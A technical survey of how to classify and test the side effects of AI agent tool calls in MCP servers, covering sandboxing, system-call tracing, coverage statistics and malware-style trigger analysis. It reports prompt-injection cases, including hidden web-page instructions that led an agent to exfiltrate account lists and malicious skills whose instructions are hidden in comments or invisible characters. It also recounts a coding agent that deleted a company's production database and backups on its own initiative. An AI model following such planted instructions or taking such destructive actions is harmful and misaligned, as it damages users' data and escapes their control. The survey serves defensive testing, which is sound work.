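A single boundary around a whole server can't adapt to different requests. Adam and colleagues instead ask tool developers to put a small sandbox around each operation that reads or writes files or uses the network. Static analysis lists the tool's effects and checks that the developer has wrapped them properly. When the agent calls the tool, the client checks the list against the user's policy and sends restrictions for that call, such as "write only in the workspace".

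They compared this design with three alternatives on replayed sessions of three scenarios, each with a version the user intended and a version with an unwanted effect. In one scenario, an agent published a project to GitHub, and only the unwanted version included a secret key. The combined design made the right decision in all six cases. Static analysis alone got five right. It blocked a legitimate file change because it couldn't tell where the tool would write. One fixed sandbox for the whole server got three right, the same as no protection.

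Six hand-picked cases are too few to estimate an error rate, and the researchers supplied the correct policy for each. The prototype also works only with tools written in Rust, and only if their developers are willing to change the code. Still, the comparison illustrates how the two methods can complement each other. Code analysis finds effects that no test triggered, and the sandboxes limit those effects once the arguments are known.

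### What the operator still has to decide in advance

Staged execution needs little prior information about the tool. Tether can check an unfamiliar program without a label for it, but someone has to label the data and destinations, for instance by marking files as secret and listing the hosts that a task may contact. Sistla and colleagues set these labels separately for each environment and task, on top of 24 shared rules. They note that practical policies for SELinux, an access-control system for Linux, took around five years of work. But labels on data still apply when the user installs a new tool.

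Tool labels are still useful where staging fails. If an operator knows that `send_email` acts through a remote service, the client can hold the call before it starts. Labels can also save time, because there is little reason to stage a tool that only computes a date.

Confinement depends more on advance decisions, since an allowlist is itself a detailed label. If the list comes from test runs, it permits whatever happened in them. The deletions by `archive_notes` would go on the list even though nobody had decided they were acceptable. Provos assumes that the program is not malicious and handles only harmless data during training, which an operator can't assume about a server from an unknown developer. Someone therefore has to review the list, especially any entry that permits deletion or network access.

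An operator can also skip the test runs and enforce the developer's own label. If a server declares `readOnlyHint: true`, the client could run it with a read-only filesystem and no network connection. If the declaration were false, the call would usually fail instead of deleting a file, so the client wouldn't have to trust the server's author. This suits tools that work only with local files, although some correctly labeled tools would fail because they write a log or a temporary file. A tool that searches a remote mailbox needs the network, and a filter that checks only the mail server's address can't distinguish a search from a deletion.

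## Do recorded events show what a call's consequence is?

All three views depend on someone reading a record of events and judging how serious the call was. A tracer records operations, such as `unlinkat` on a path or `connect` to an address, whereas a consequence class is about whether the user can put things right afterwards. To get from one to the other, the tester works out what an event did to files, programs or outside parties, and then decides how serious that effect is. For an event *e* in a call that starts in state *s*,

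class(e) = c(g(e, s), k)

Here *g* gives the event's effect, *c* gives the effect's class, and *k* stands for relevant facts that the trace doesn't contain, such as whether the user has a backup. The label can be wrong if the call didn't cause the event, the event doesn't reveal its effect, or the tester doesn't know *k*.

### Rules for labelling events

The following rules classify a tool call's consequence using the system calls that succeeded and a comparison of the files before and after the tool call. Where the evidence is incomplete, they mostly assign the more serious class.

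| Recorded event | Effect | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Opens a file only to read it, or checks its dates | Looks at stored data | Read only |
| Creates a file where there was none | Adds data | Reversible change |
| Renames a file to an unused path | Moves data | Reversible change |
| Deletes a file that the same call created | None that lasts | Read only |
| Deletes a file that existed before the call | Removes data | Irreversible change, unless an identical copy remains |
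| Changes the contents of an existing file | Replaces data | Irreversible change, unless a copy of the old version remains |
| Starts another program | Whatever that program does | Code execution if the arguments supplied the program or command; otherwise the worst class among the program's own events |
| Sends data to an outside host | Passes information to another party | Data sent outside |
| Sends a request to a local service that was already running | Unknown | Unresolved until the tester examines the service |

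An `unlinkat` call looks the same in both deletion rows, so to tell them apart the tester needs a list of the files that existed before the call. To apply the rule for programs, the tester needs to pass a unique argument value, such as `mark-7731`. If the call starts a shell whose command contains that value, the agent can probably make the tool run other commands. If the value only reaches `tar` as a folder name, it is data.

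The network rule is coarse because even a weather lookup sends the name of a city. An operator who applied the rule strictly would hold weather lookups along with real leaks. Most operators would want a list of accepted hosts and request types.

In the trace of `archive_notes` without a sync token, the date checks and the reads by `tar` are read-only events. The server deletes the `list.txt` it created, so this file doesn't count. Starting `tar` isn't code execution, because the developer chose the program and the agent's arguments only select the notes. The new archive is a reversible change. The only other change is the deletion of `plan.md` and `ideas.md`, which existed before the call, so the call is labeled irreversible under the rules until the tester finds copies.

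A canary in the archive proves only that one line of a note survived, so the tester has to unpack the archive and compare the whole files with the originals. If they match, the tester can classify the call as a reversible change. This is compatible with the rule that failing to find harm never lowers a class, because the tester has found a copy. But the label applies only to this call. If the tool always names its archive `notes.tar.gz`, next month's call could overwrite the only remaining copy of both notes.

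### Subtracting the runtime's own activity

An MCP server usually runs on a language runtime, such as Node for JavaScript, which opens library files, reads settings and starts threads before any tool does anything. The tester can subtract these events by using a recording of the idle server as a baseline:

Attributed events = Events(run with the call) − Events(baseline)

Two events match if they record the same operation on the same object. Process numbers and times can't be used for matching because they change between runs.

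An idle server is an imperfect baseline because many servers load a library only when a tool first needs it, and Python normally saves a compiled copy of each module it imports. The first calendar search could therefore appear to create files, and a read-only tool would count as making changes under the rules. To avoid this, the tester can make one warm-up call, restore the test data without restarting the server, and record the second call.

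Subtraction can also remove too much. Suppose a server uploads usage statistics every minute. The uploads appear in the baseline, so subtraction removes them from every tool's record. No single tool caused them, but anyone who installs the server still sends data outside. The tester should label the baseline separately and attach that label to the server. Subtraction also hides a tool's read of a settings file if the runtime reads the same file.

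*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor that filters events inside the kernel, keeping only those from the agent and its descendant processes. This removes the activity of unrelated programs, but a tool and its language runtime normally share a process, so filtering by process can't separate their events.

In MCP-FSD, Huang and colleagues include the runtime's files among those that each tool may read, rather than subtracting the runtime's file activity. Their survey also illustrates that file activity is a weak signal. Of 4,806 servers, 787 (16.4%) appeared able to use files although their category was unrelated to file management. Many servers legitimately store their own data, so the researchers treat this as a reason to look more closely, not as a violation.

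### What nine out of nine means for mcp-sec-audit

The results for mcp-sec-audit, a system by Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, are hard to interpret without a baseline. Its fuzzer sends the server many awkward inputs while an eBPF monitor logs activity in the server's container. Rules then convert the log into capabilities, such as writing files or running commands, and the risk score is a weighted sum of the confidence in each capability.

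The sandbox runs found capabilities in all nine deliberately vulnerable servers, and the static scan found them in two. The scan missed the seven JavaScript servers because it can't yet analyse JavaScript, so this is a weak test of static analysis in general.

| Server | Language | Static score | Dynamic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| File workspace | Python | 29.0 | 48.5 |
| Wikipedia search | Python | 15.0 | 34.2 |
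| Execution of malicious code | JavaScript | 0.0 | 65.3 |
| Exposed secrets | JavaScript | 0.0 | 62.3 |
| Five others, each with a different flaw or form of attack | JavaScript | 0.0 | 60.7 each |

The server that runs whatever code it receives scored only 4.6 points more than the one with outdated libraries. Every JavaScript server scored higher than both Python servers, which suggests that the score partly reflects activity common to Node servers, though the paper doesn't test this. The five servers with identical scores also come from the same collection and received the same kinds of hostile input, so shared code or error handling could be responsible.

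Scoring a JavaScript server whose only tool returns a fixed greeting would help distinguish between these explanations. The test included no harmless server, so a monitor that flagged every program would also have found nine out of nine.

Even with a perfect baseline, a call's capabilities don't determine its consequence class. A call that "writes files" could add a line to a log or replace the only copy of a contract.

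### When the trace is the same but the call is not

Consider two hypothetical tools for an online shop, `find_product` and `place_order`. Each opens an encrypted connection to the same host, sends about a kilobyte and receives a short reply. If call *x* is a search and call *y* is a purchase, it is possible that

Trace(x) = Trace(y) but class(x) ≠ class(y)

Any rule that uses only the trace must give both calls the same label, so it mislabels at least one of them. Repeating the calls doesn't help, so the tester needs more information, such as the contents of the requests.

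Recorded events can fail to show a serious consequence. In April 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The agent had run into a password problem during a routine task and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* reports that the deletion took nine seconds and one request to Railway, the company that hosted the database. The request also deleted the backups, which were in the same volume. A system call recorder on the agent's machine would have logged little more than an encrypted connection to Railway.

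Knowing the web address wouldn't have helped much either. Railway's interface uses GraphQL, a query language in which harmless reads and permanent deletions commonly go to the same address. They differ in the body of the request, which here named the operation `volumeDelete`.

A proxy is one way to read the body. AgentSight instead attaches eBPF programs to `SSL_read` and `SSL_write`, the encryption library functions that many programs use to receive and send data. These hooks copy the text before encryption or after decryption, so the program doesn't have to accept a proxy's certificate. Zheng and colleagues use the hooks to read the agent's exchanges with its language model, but a tester could attach them to an MCP server. A tool that uses a different encryption library would need different hooks.

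AgentSight then links the model's replies to system events by looking for events within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a reply, and for file names, addresses or commands from the reply that reappear in system calls. In one test, a web page with hidden instructions led a coding agent to send a list of the machine's user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, from which a second language model judged the agent's actions inconsistent with its task. This result is encouraging, but an error rate can't be estimated from a single attack.

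Zheng and colleagues mainly address the gap between what an agent intends and what it does. Assigning a consequence class is somewhat easier because intent usually doesn't matter. Deleting a volume that has no backup is irreversible even if the user asked for it.

Confusing the two questions makes some correct results look like errors, as with the legitimate but powerful skills that Liu and colleagues flagged. *Towards Measuring Supply Chain Attacks on Package Managers for Interpreted Languages* (2020) describes similar cases among ordinary software packages. One package, `stannp`, contacted an online service during installation to convert its documentation to another format. The researchers judged this harmless, but the package did send data outside, so the network rule classifies it correctly.

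Another package in that study, `net_http_detector`, downloads code from GitHub and evaluates it. A runtime can do this without starting a new program, and the trace would then contain a connection but no sign of code execution. The rule for programs reliably detects only those that run as separate processes.

Before a call, *MCPShield* (2026) gives the server an explicit scope of permitted files and network addresses. If every recorded event complies with that scope, it marks the run as trusted. Otherwise, it uses a language model to classify the events as suspicious or not. The model might correctly classify a strange-looking write as only a cache write. But a purchase sent to a permitted shop complies with the scope as well as a search does, so the event may never be passed to the model. Even if it were, the model couldn't distinguish the purchase from a search unless the record also included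 the decoded request.

### When the same deletion has different consequences

Even a fully decoded request may not show which consequence class a call belongs to. A deletion can be harmless if the file is temporary, or destroy years of work if the file is the only copy of a thesis. The tester can look for other copies of a local file in the sandbox, but can't check whether the user has one on a disconnected backup drive. For remote services, the consequence depends on what the provider does with deleted data.

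Railway's `volumeDelete` request went from irreversible to reversible without any change in its text or in the tool that sent it. After another customer lost a volume in April 2026, a Railway employee, sam-a, explained in the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. A volume deleted through the website could be restored for 48 hours. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that Railway extended this restore period to the API after the PocketOS deletion.

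Railway was able to recover PocketOS's data, but that doesn't make the original call reversible in a useful sense. More than 30 hours after the deletion, the founder still didn't know whether recovery was possible, and an operator can't base an approval policy on exceptional help from a provider.

The service's reply can also be misleading. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, the Railway user meirelon received the reply `volumeDelete: true` but still saw the volume in the list. meirelon concluded that the deletion had failed and repeated it several times. Railway had queued the volume for deletion and was keeping it for 48 hours. A tester could wrongly conclude from the reply that the data was gone, or from the list that nothing had happened. To label the call correctly, as a change the user can reverse for two days, the tester has to know Railway's policy.

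### Judging calls from the agent's messages

An alternative to recording system events is to read what the agent and its tools send each other. *Parasites in the Toolchain* does this on a large scale. The researchers collected 12,230 tools from 1,360 MCP servers. Using a language model followed by manual checks, they found 5,666 whose descriptions suggested a risky capability, which could be bringing in outside text, reading private data or sending data out.

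For each suspected capability, they wrote a prompt naming the tool and used a program that imitates a keyboard and mouse to send it to a real agent application. They planted canaries where possible. A language model then read the chat log, including the tool calls and replies, and judged whether the tool had shown the capability. Three people checked each judgement. The tests confirmed suspected capabilities in 1,062 tools, or 8.7% of the full collection.

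About 30% of the servers needed access tokens that the researchers couldn't easily get. Others needed databases or desktop programs, or didn't run reliably. Many of the unconfirmed tools may well have the capability their descriptions suggest, so the fall from 5,666 to 1,062 isn't a false-positive rate for the descriptions.

Compared with human reviewers' reading of the same logs, the verifier, a model that reads the logs, had a precision of 95.1% and a recall (the share of true cases found) of 98.8%. If a log omitted an effect, the model and the reviewers could both miss it, and the scores would still be high. The reviewers also saw the model's reasoning before they decided, which may have drawn them towards its answers. Agreement among the reviewers was substantial, at 0.72 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement.

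The rule for detecting when data is sent out is also fairly weak. It checks for a call to a network tool with private data in its arguments, which shows that the agent tried to send the data but not that the data arrived. In a separate experiment on ten chains of tools, the researchers checked the receiving end and found that private data arrived in 36 of 100 attempts, although many of the failures may have come from the agent ignoring the planted instructions.

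Messages are easier to read than system traces. If the agent calls `send_mail`, the message log contains the recipient and the text, while a system trace contains an encrypted connection to a mail server. But the log can omit any effect that the tool doesn't report, such as the deletions by `archive_notes`.

When a server runs on someone else's machine, a tester may see only messages and their timing. In *Exposed by Design*, one server took 11.9 seconds to answer a request that pointed it at an internal cloud address, compared with 0.3 seconds normally. The researcher took the delay as evidence that the server had tried to reach the address. The researcher scored such findings by confidence, giving confirmed code execution 85 to 100 and a matching phrase alone less than 40, and described these thresholds as heuristics.

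System events are therefore the best evidence for some questions about a call and poor evidence for others.

| Question | Best evidence |
|---|---|
| Did a local file change? | System calls and a comparison of the files |
| Did a separate program start? | System calls |
| Which host did the tool contact? | Network capture |
| Did the tool search, buy or delete something remotely? | The decoded request, checked against the service's own records |
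| Can the user undo it? | For local files, a search for copies; for remote data, the service's retention policy |

Of the five classes, recorded events can usually identify read-only calls and reversible changes when the tool works entirely on local files. They can also identify an irreversible local change if the tester knows about backups. They show that a call contacted an outside host, but not always what data it sent. For a mailbox, shop or hosted database, system events alone can't distinguish read-only calls from reversible or irreversible changes.

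### How to measure the accuracy of the labels

A suitable experiment would use a fixed set of calls and test only how the rules turn recorded events into labels. Otherwise, a wrong label could mean either that the rules misread an event or that the test runs never triggered it. The sample should contain many servers in several languages, with both harmless and dangerous tools. Tracing at this scale is practical. *A Large-scale Fine-grained Analysis of Packages in Open-Source Software Ecosystems* (2024) used `strace` to record the installation of 1,822 legitimate and 686 malicious JavaScript packages.

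The sample should also include matched pairs, such as a search and a purchase on the same host, or the deletion of a file with and without a backup. When the traces in each pair are identical, rules based only on the trace can get at most half of the labels right. The tester could then easily measure how much other information improves accuracy.

Experimenters need records from the receiving end to know what really happened. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026), a benchmark for agent systems like those built on MCP, shows how to get these records from simulated services instead of real ones. The simulated services record each write in one ledger and each outside delivery in another, along with the target and full content. The ledgers distinguish a first write from a repeated one, and a dry run, which only previews a change, adds nothing to them.

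Experts would then assign the correct consequence classes. They could follow the sensible procedure that Ji and colleagues used in their study of vulnerabilities. Three researchers analysed the traces independently, resolved their disagreements in a common guideline and re-examined all 52 cases under it. The experts should see the source code, the ledgers, the backup arrangements and the service's policy on deleted data, but not the labels that the rules produced.

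The experimenters would apply the rules to the same calls four times, adding information each time:

1. The raw system events.
2. The events after subtraction of a baseline.
3. The remaining events with decoded requests.
4. All of this with facts about backups and the remote service.

The change in accuracy at each step would show how much of the error came from the runtime, from missing meaning and from missing context. A separate trial with only the agent's messages would provide a comparison with the method in *Parasites in the Toolchain*.

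Reference labels can be wrong as well. *DySec* (2025) presents a system that monitors Python package installation with eBPF, and reports an accuracy of 95.99%. The system flagged 11 packages that PyPI, the main Python repository, classified as benign, and manual analysis confirmed that six were malicious. The experts should therefore re-examine the cases where their labels disagree with the rules, along with a random sample of the cases where they agree, because reviewing only the disagreements can raise the rules' measured accuracy but can't lower it.

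As in a test of profiling, the most important figure is the share of serious calls that the rules put in too low a class. Showing that this share is small takes a fairly large sample. If the true share were 1%, a random sample of 299 serious calls would contain no such error only about 5% of the time, because 0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05. Claiming with 95% confidence that the share is below 1% therefore requires at least 299 serious calls with no errors. These calls have to be largely independent, so 299 deletions through the same server wouldn't qualify. The experimenters should report unresolved calls separately.

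## Code paths that test runs do not trigger

Labelling rules apply only to events that occur during a test run. When `archive_notes` runs without a `SYNC_TOKEN`, its upload code does not execute, so the tester has no upload to label. Coverage, the share of a tool's possible behaviour that the test runs exercise, can fall short at four points.

| What goes wrong | What the tester sees | What may help |
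|---|---|---|
| The server does not start | No reply to `tools/list` | Missing libraries, settings or test accounts |
| Nobody calls the tool | No `tools/call` request for it | Calling every tool on the list, including the destructive ones |
| The tool rejects the arguments early | An error and very few events | Realistic arguments and objects for them to refer to |
| The call never takes a certain branch | A successful call with an ordinary trace | Other starting states, or a look at the code |

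Startup failures are common. SandScope completed scans of only 35 of 91 repositories, and between 12% and 86% of local servers started for MCP-FSD, depending on the programming language. A tester can count these failures, along with uncalled tools and rejected arguments, but an untaken branch leaves no sign. If an upload happens only in a branch that the test did not take, the results look the same as those for a tool that has no upload.

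Testers can easily underestimate how much code an early rejection skips. If a tester gives an email tool a fake password, the mail server refuses the login and the code after the login never runs. The trace still contains a connection and a reply, so it can look like a normal call.

### What a series of clean runs proves

Suppose that a side effect would appear with probability *p* in any one run, and that the runs are independent. The probability that *n* runs all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper bound:

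p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true probability were above this bound, a series of *n* clean runs would happen less than 5% of the time.

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the effect's probability per run |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

For large *n*, the bound is close to 3/n. Liu and colleagues ran each skill three to five times in their search for malicious skills, so even under ideal conditions, a clean result was compatible with an effect that occurs about half the time. Even a bound of 1% is not very reassuring, because an agent that calls a tool 1,000 times would trigger an effect with a probability of 1% about ten times, which is a lot if the effect is an irreversible deletion.

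Only runs that could have shown the effect belong in *n*. If a tester makes 60 calls and the tool rejects the arguments in 45 of them, *n* is 15 and the bound rises from 4.9% to 18%. The runs must also differ. If a tool always behaves the same way given the same arguments and starting state, 300 identical tests provide no more evidence than one.

### Estimating what the next run will reveal

The bound uses only the fact that one particular effect never appeared. The Good–Turing estimate also uses what did appear. Group the runs so that two runs belong together if they had the same set of side effects, and let *f₁* be the number of groups that contain exactly one run. The estimated probability that the next run will show something new is

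U ≈ f₁/n

If four sets of effects each appeared exactly once in 200 runs, the estimated chance that another run will produce a set not yet seen is 4/200, or 2%. The estimate comes from leaving out each run in turn and checking whether any of the other 199 produced the same set of effects. Only four runs have no match.

Alan Turing developed the method while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War, and ecologists use it to estimate how many species a survey has missed. Böhme (2018) applied it to software testing in *STADS*. In his main example, a fuzzer (a program that generates test inputs automatically) ran for a week on an image-reading library. He treated each path through the code as a species, and counted a path that ended in a crash as different from one that didn't.

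| Time | Inputs tried | Paths seen exactly once | Estimated chance that the next input finds a new path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 63.6 million | 447 | 7 in a million |
| 24 hours | 124.8 million | 95 | 0.8 in a million |

The fuzzer never crashed the library. Any crash would have counted as a new path, so the chance that the next input causes a crash is at most the chance that it takes a new path. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes the framework as independent of the programming language, the execution environment and the aim of the tests. A tester could therefore count each distinct set of side effects as a species. The estimated chance of a new species would then be an approximate upper limit on the chance that the next run shows a deletion or upload that no earlier run did.

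Böhme's figures also show how such extrapolation can go wrong. A related formula estimates the total number of paths from the number seen once and the number seen twice. After 24 hours, the fuzzer's estimated coverage was 97.9%, which implies about 5,200 paths in total. By the end of the week the fuzzer had found 5,392, so the true coverage after a day was at most about 94%. Böhme recommends treating such totals as lower bounds, because a single condition that is hard to satisfy can hide all the behaviour that depends on it.

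Tests of agent tools are also much smaller. Böhme cites a proof that the mean squared error of the Good–Turing estimate is less than 1/n. For 200 runs, this guarantees only a typical error below about seven percentage points, which is of little use when the estimate is 2%. If all 200 runs have the same effects, *f₁* and the estimate are both zero, but the 95% upper bound on the probability of an unseen effect is still 1.5%.

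### When the tests differ from real use

Both calculations apply to real calls only if the tester draws arguments and starting states in roughly the proportions that the tool will meet in use. Suppose the copying tool's "mirror" option, which deletes surplus files from the destination, is on and has files to delete in one test run out of 1,000. After 300 clean runs, the tester can correctly report a bound of 1%, but a user who mirrors a changing folder every night may lose files nearly every time.

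Böhme counts environment variables, configuration and the values that system calls return as part of a program's input, but notes that most fuzzers vary few of these. His estimates hold only for inputs the fuzzer can generate, so they could not account for the upload by `archive_notes` if no test sets a token. Taking test calls from the logs of real agents would help with ordinary use, but not with calls that an attacker has influenced.

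A bound on how often an effect occurs across random runs can be true but useless if someone deliberately made the trigger rare. *Automatically Identifying Trigger-based Behavior in Malware* (Brumley, Hartwig and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of a worm that attacks a website only if the worm's clock reads 10:06 on 9 November, one of the year's 525,600 minutes. A tester who ran the worm at 300 random minutes of the year would have about a 0.06% chance of seeing the attack. The resulting bound of 1% would be true, but it would not help, because the worm's author did not choose the minute at random and every copy can attack in that same minute.

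Secret phrases are even harder to find by chance. There are about 209 billion strings of eight lowercase letters, so at one run per second a tester would need more than 6,600 years to try them all. Good–Turing estimation doesn't help either, because it relies on behaviour seen once or twice to estimate what remains unseen, and a hidden command can exist without any related behaviour that tests would occasionally reveal. Böhme compares this to a survey of the world's rainforests that leaves out Madagascar, which has many species found nowhere else.

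### Reaching the other branch

Malware analysts have tried to reach untaken branches without waiting for the input that triggers them. If the tool's source code is available, a simple first step is to record which lines ran and look at those that didn't. If one of those lines deletes files, it is an obvious candidate for another test.

A test run can execute a line of code without revealing all of its possible side effects. Böhme argues that a test suite can take every branch in a program without giving any degree of confidence that the program is correct. For example, a test of the Steam updater on a normal installation would run the deletion command and mark that line as covered, but the same line deleted files it shouldn't have when it ran with an empty variable.

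*Exploring Multiple Execution Paths for Malware Analysis* (Moser, Kruegel and Kirda, 2007) describes a system that follows both branches of a decision in a program. The system runs a Windows program in an emulator and labels the data that the program gets from files, the network, the clock and similar sources. The labels follow the data as the program copies it and calculates with it. When a decision depends on labelled data, the system saves a snapshot of the program's memory and lets the program continue. When the program is about to exit, the system restores the snapshot, changes the data so that the decision goes the other way, and continues from there.

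Their example is a program that reads a number *x* and prints "ok" if *x* is greater than 0 and less than 2. If it reads 2, the first comparison succeeds and the second fails, so the program is about to exit without printing. The system has saved a snapshot at each comparison. It returns to the second one and looks for a value that is less than 2 but still greater than 0. It writes 1 into memory, and the program prints "ok". Then it returns to the first comparison, picks a value of 0 or less, and lets the program exit. The system's report lists the print statement and the condition that leads to it.

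Changing *x* also requires changing any value the program has already computed from it and stored, such as twice *x*. Otherwise the program reaches a state that no real input could produce, and may crash or do something it could never do in practice. Moser and colleagues therefore track how every labelled value depends on the original input, and use only values that are consistent with the earlier decisions.

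On real malware, the system found damage routines that ran only at certain times and behaviour that depended on whether particular files existed. It also extracted the commands a bot would respond to and what each one did. Moser and colleagues report that many samples behaved differently depending on such input, so a single run doesn't reliably show what a hostile program does. This doesn't establish how often ordinary agent tools behave the same way, since their developers have less reason to hide anything but often include optional features.

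Brumley and colleagues compute a triggering input instead of editing a running program's memory. The analyst first chooses which kinds of input might act as triggers, such as the clock or the network. Their system, MineSweeper, treats these inputs as unknowns and collects the conditions along each path. For the worm, the conditions are

day = 9 ∧ hour = 10 ∧ month = 11 ∧ minute = 6

A solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a formula, then either finds them or shows that the path is impossible. MineSweeper runs the original program with these values so the analyst can watch the attack in a controlled environment. It needs no source code and can handle programs that unpack their code only as they run.

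MineSweeper usually took less than 30 minutes per program to do work that Brumley and colleagues say might take days by hand. They tested it on several real malware samples, which shows that the method can work but not how often. If the solver takes too long, MineSweeper gives up on that path and tries another, and there are some conditions the solver cannot handle at all.

The most direct method is forced execution, which makes the program take a branch regardless of the condition. X-Force, a research system from 2014, does this. Forcing doesn't depend on finding a suitable input, so it can reach code behind a condition that a solver can't handle. However, the forced path may be one that could never occur in a real run. If a tester forces `archive_notes` past its check for a sync token, the tool may try to use a token that doesn't exist and crash before the upload. A worse case is a tool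 that deletes a folder only after the user types "yes". If a tester forces that branch, the sandbox will record a deletion without confirmation, which the tool never performs in real use.

| Method | What it changes | What a recorded effect establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring both branches | Input data in the memory of a running program | The effect can occur, if the changed data could occur and the changes are consistent |
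| Solving for the trigger | The input to a new run | The effect occurs with that input |
| Forced execution | The outcome of the decision itself | The program contains code for the effect, but perhaps no real call reaches it |

Another approach searches for code that produces a known behaviour instead of trying to run it. Slides by Zanero describe tests of one such system, Reanimator, on collections that included 10,238 bots controlled through chat channels. Reanimator found a lot of functionality that had not appeared when the programs ran. As with forced execution, finding the code doesn't show that anything can trigger it.

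None of these methods transfers easily to agent tools. Moser and colleagues mostly label the results of system calls, so a tester would also have to label the tool's arguments and environment variables. Their snapshots restore a program's memory, but they don't restore a deleted database record or recall an email, so changes made by the first branch can still be in place when the second starts. There can also be too many paths to explore, since 20 independent yes-or-no decisions give more than a million combinations.

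Many MCP servers are written in Python or JavaScript, so the processor runs the language's interpreter, and a system that analyses machine code would spend much of its time on branches inside that interpreter. However, a tester who installs such a server usually receives readable source code. Searching it for environment variables, dates and options, then setting each one in a test, is a much easier way to find an accidental trigger like `SYNC_TOKEN`.

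### When a model chooses the path

Test runs can also miss a skill's behaviour because its instructions do nothing until a language model reads them, and the model decides whether to load the skill, which scripts to run and which steps to refuse. Two runs can therefore differ even with the same files and request. In the AgentSpy experiment, the agent carried out the planted attacks in 18 of 25 runs.

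If a model takes a harmful step with probability *q* in each run, *k* independent runs will all miss it with probability (1 − q)ᵏ. For q = 0.5, five runs would all miss it about 3% of the time. But if the tester's model always refuses the step, *q* is zero and no number of runs will reveal it, while a more compliant model might take the step on the first attempt. The coverage of a skill therefore depends on the model as well as the arguments and starting state.

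In most studies, nobody knows how much behaviour the runs missed. *MalSkillBench* is useful here because its researchers created most of the malicious skills themselves and recorded what each was supposed to do. They ran every candidate in a container, with a request that matched the skill's advertised purpose, and stopped each run after 360 seconds. They confirmed the expected behaviour in 3,214 of 3,757 candidates (85.6%), but not in the other 543.

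| Location of the attack | Candidates | Confirmed | Not confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 1,425 | 1,346 (94.5%) | 79 |
| Instructions and a script together | 618 | 568 (91.9%) | 50 |
| Instructions only | 1,714 | 1,300 (75.8%) | 414 |

Attacks in the instructions account for three quarters of the failures, but many of them aim to change what the agent says or which rules it follows, which may have no side effect. For the nine kinds of attack that act on the machine, such as stealing a password or encrypting files, the confirmation rate was 88.2% when the attack was in the instructions only. The failure rate was therefore 11.8%, still about twice the rate for attacks in code.

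Hiding the instructions from human readers also made them less likely to work, since the agent may miss them too. The researchers confirmed 89.7% of candidates when the whole skill served as a cover story for the attack, but only 62.5% when the instructions were in comments or invisible characters.

Some of the 543 failures happened for reasons other than an untaken branch. Either the agent never used the skill, or a script stopped at a syntax error, in which case the attack would also fail on a user's machine. However, the researchers gave failed candidates up to three rounds of repair, using feedback from the failed run. If the 3,757 includes each candidate only once, the first run probably missed more than the final figures show.

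The confirmation rates are also generous because, for attacks in the instructions, they count cases where the agent noticed the attack and refused it. That makes sense for building a collection of malicious skills, but a refusal gives a tester no side effects to record. The researchers also knew what they were looking for, whereas a tester with an unfamiliar skill doesn't know which request will trigger the behaviour or which file or address to watch.

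Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) measured how much running a skill in a sandbox, in addition to reading it, helps to detect whether it is malicious in *The Devil Wears Markdown*. They ran each skill once for up to 300 seconds, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the agent. They told the agent to try safe actions, such as setup checks and dry runs, and to skip dangerous ones and explain why. Other language models then judged whether each skill was malicious, using different combinations of evidence. The test set had 80 malicious and 60 benign skills.

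| Evidence given to the judging models | Malicious skills missed, of 80 | Benign skills flagged, of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| The skill's files | 26 | 21 |
| Files and static analysis | 52 | 3 |
| Files and the sandbox run | 17 | 5 |
| All three | 12 | 5 |

The run reduced both kinds of error, so even one short test can be informative. Truong-Le and colleagues still warn against treating a clean run as proof that a skill is benign. They did not repeat the runs, so they could not measure how much the results depended on what the agent happened to try.

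The models caught 63 malicious skills with the help of the sandbox run, but not all of these were observed attacks, because a dangerous command that the agent skipped still counted as evidence of intent if the researchers could trace it to the skill's own files. This is a sensible way to test a skill without letting it do harm. But for a consequence class, it is closer to reading the instructions than to recording an effect, and it can't show what the skipped command would have done.

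The choice of skills may also have helped. Half of the malicious skills in the full collection came from *MalSkillBench*, which selected most of its malicious skills because they had already worked in a sandbox. That selection removes many of the skills that show no malicious behavior in a sandbox, which are the ones a run is most likely to miss.

A tester can depend less on the model by running a skill's scripts directly, with each of their options. Testing its instructions still requires a model, and it makes sense to use one or more compliant models in the sandbox, because a cautious model makes a skill look safer than it will be for a user whose model is less careful.

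### Three responses to untested paths

A tool's profile could list the options, branches and starting states that the tests exercised, and the client could hold any call outside them. How much this protects depends on how strictly the client compares calls. Caruca's test runs matched nearly 98% of real invocations only when its developers ignored most differences between text strings, and a call containing a secret phrase may differ from a tested call only in its text. The client also needs to be told which parts of the state to check. A call to `archive_notes` looks the same with or without a sync token, so a profile built without varying the token would give the client no reason to check for one.

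Under the rule that traces count only as positive evidence, an untested path can't lower a tool's class, but it can leave a class that is too low uncorrected. Methods for reaching other branches help by finding more reasons to raise a class. Because a raised class is permanent, an effect from a forced path should count only after the tester has found a real input that leads to it. Until then, the tester can mark the effect as suspected and hold the tool's calls.

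Checking or confining each real call avoids much of the problem, because the operator only has to deal with the branch that the call takes. If a hidden trigger makes a staged tool delete a folder, the deletion appears in the list of changes before anyone applies it. Confinement gives less protection, because a tool with a hidden trigger can still misuse whatever the allowlist permits. For example, an allowlist that lets `archive_notes` delete old notes from a folder would normally also let it delete new ones.

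## Side effects that depend on the machine, the data and the time

A tool can behave differently on a user's machine than in a sandbox even without a hidden trigger. The call `archive_notes("/home/test/notes", 30)` can belong to any of three consequence classes, depending on the state of the machine when the call starts.

| Starting state | What the call does | Class |
|---|---|---|
| The folder is empty | Reads the folder and stops | Read only |
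| The folder contains old notes | Archives the notes and deletes the originals | Irreversible change, unless the tester finds identical copies |
| The folder contains old notes and `SYNC_TOKEN` is set | Does the same, then uploads the archive | Data sent outside |

The date can also change the class. If a user last edited a note on 1 June, the call does not delete it on 20 June but does on 10 July, even if nobody has touched the folder in between. These invented examples show other ordinary conditions with similar effects.

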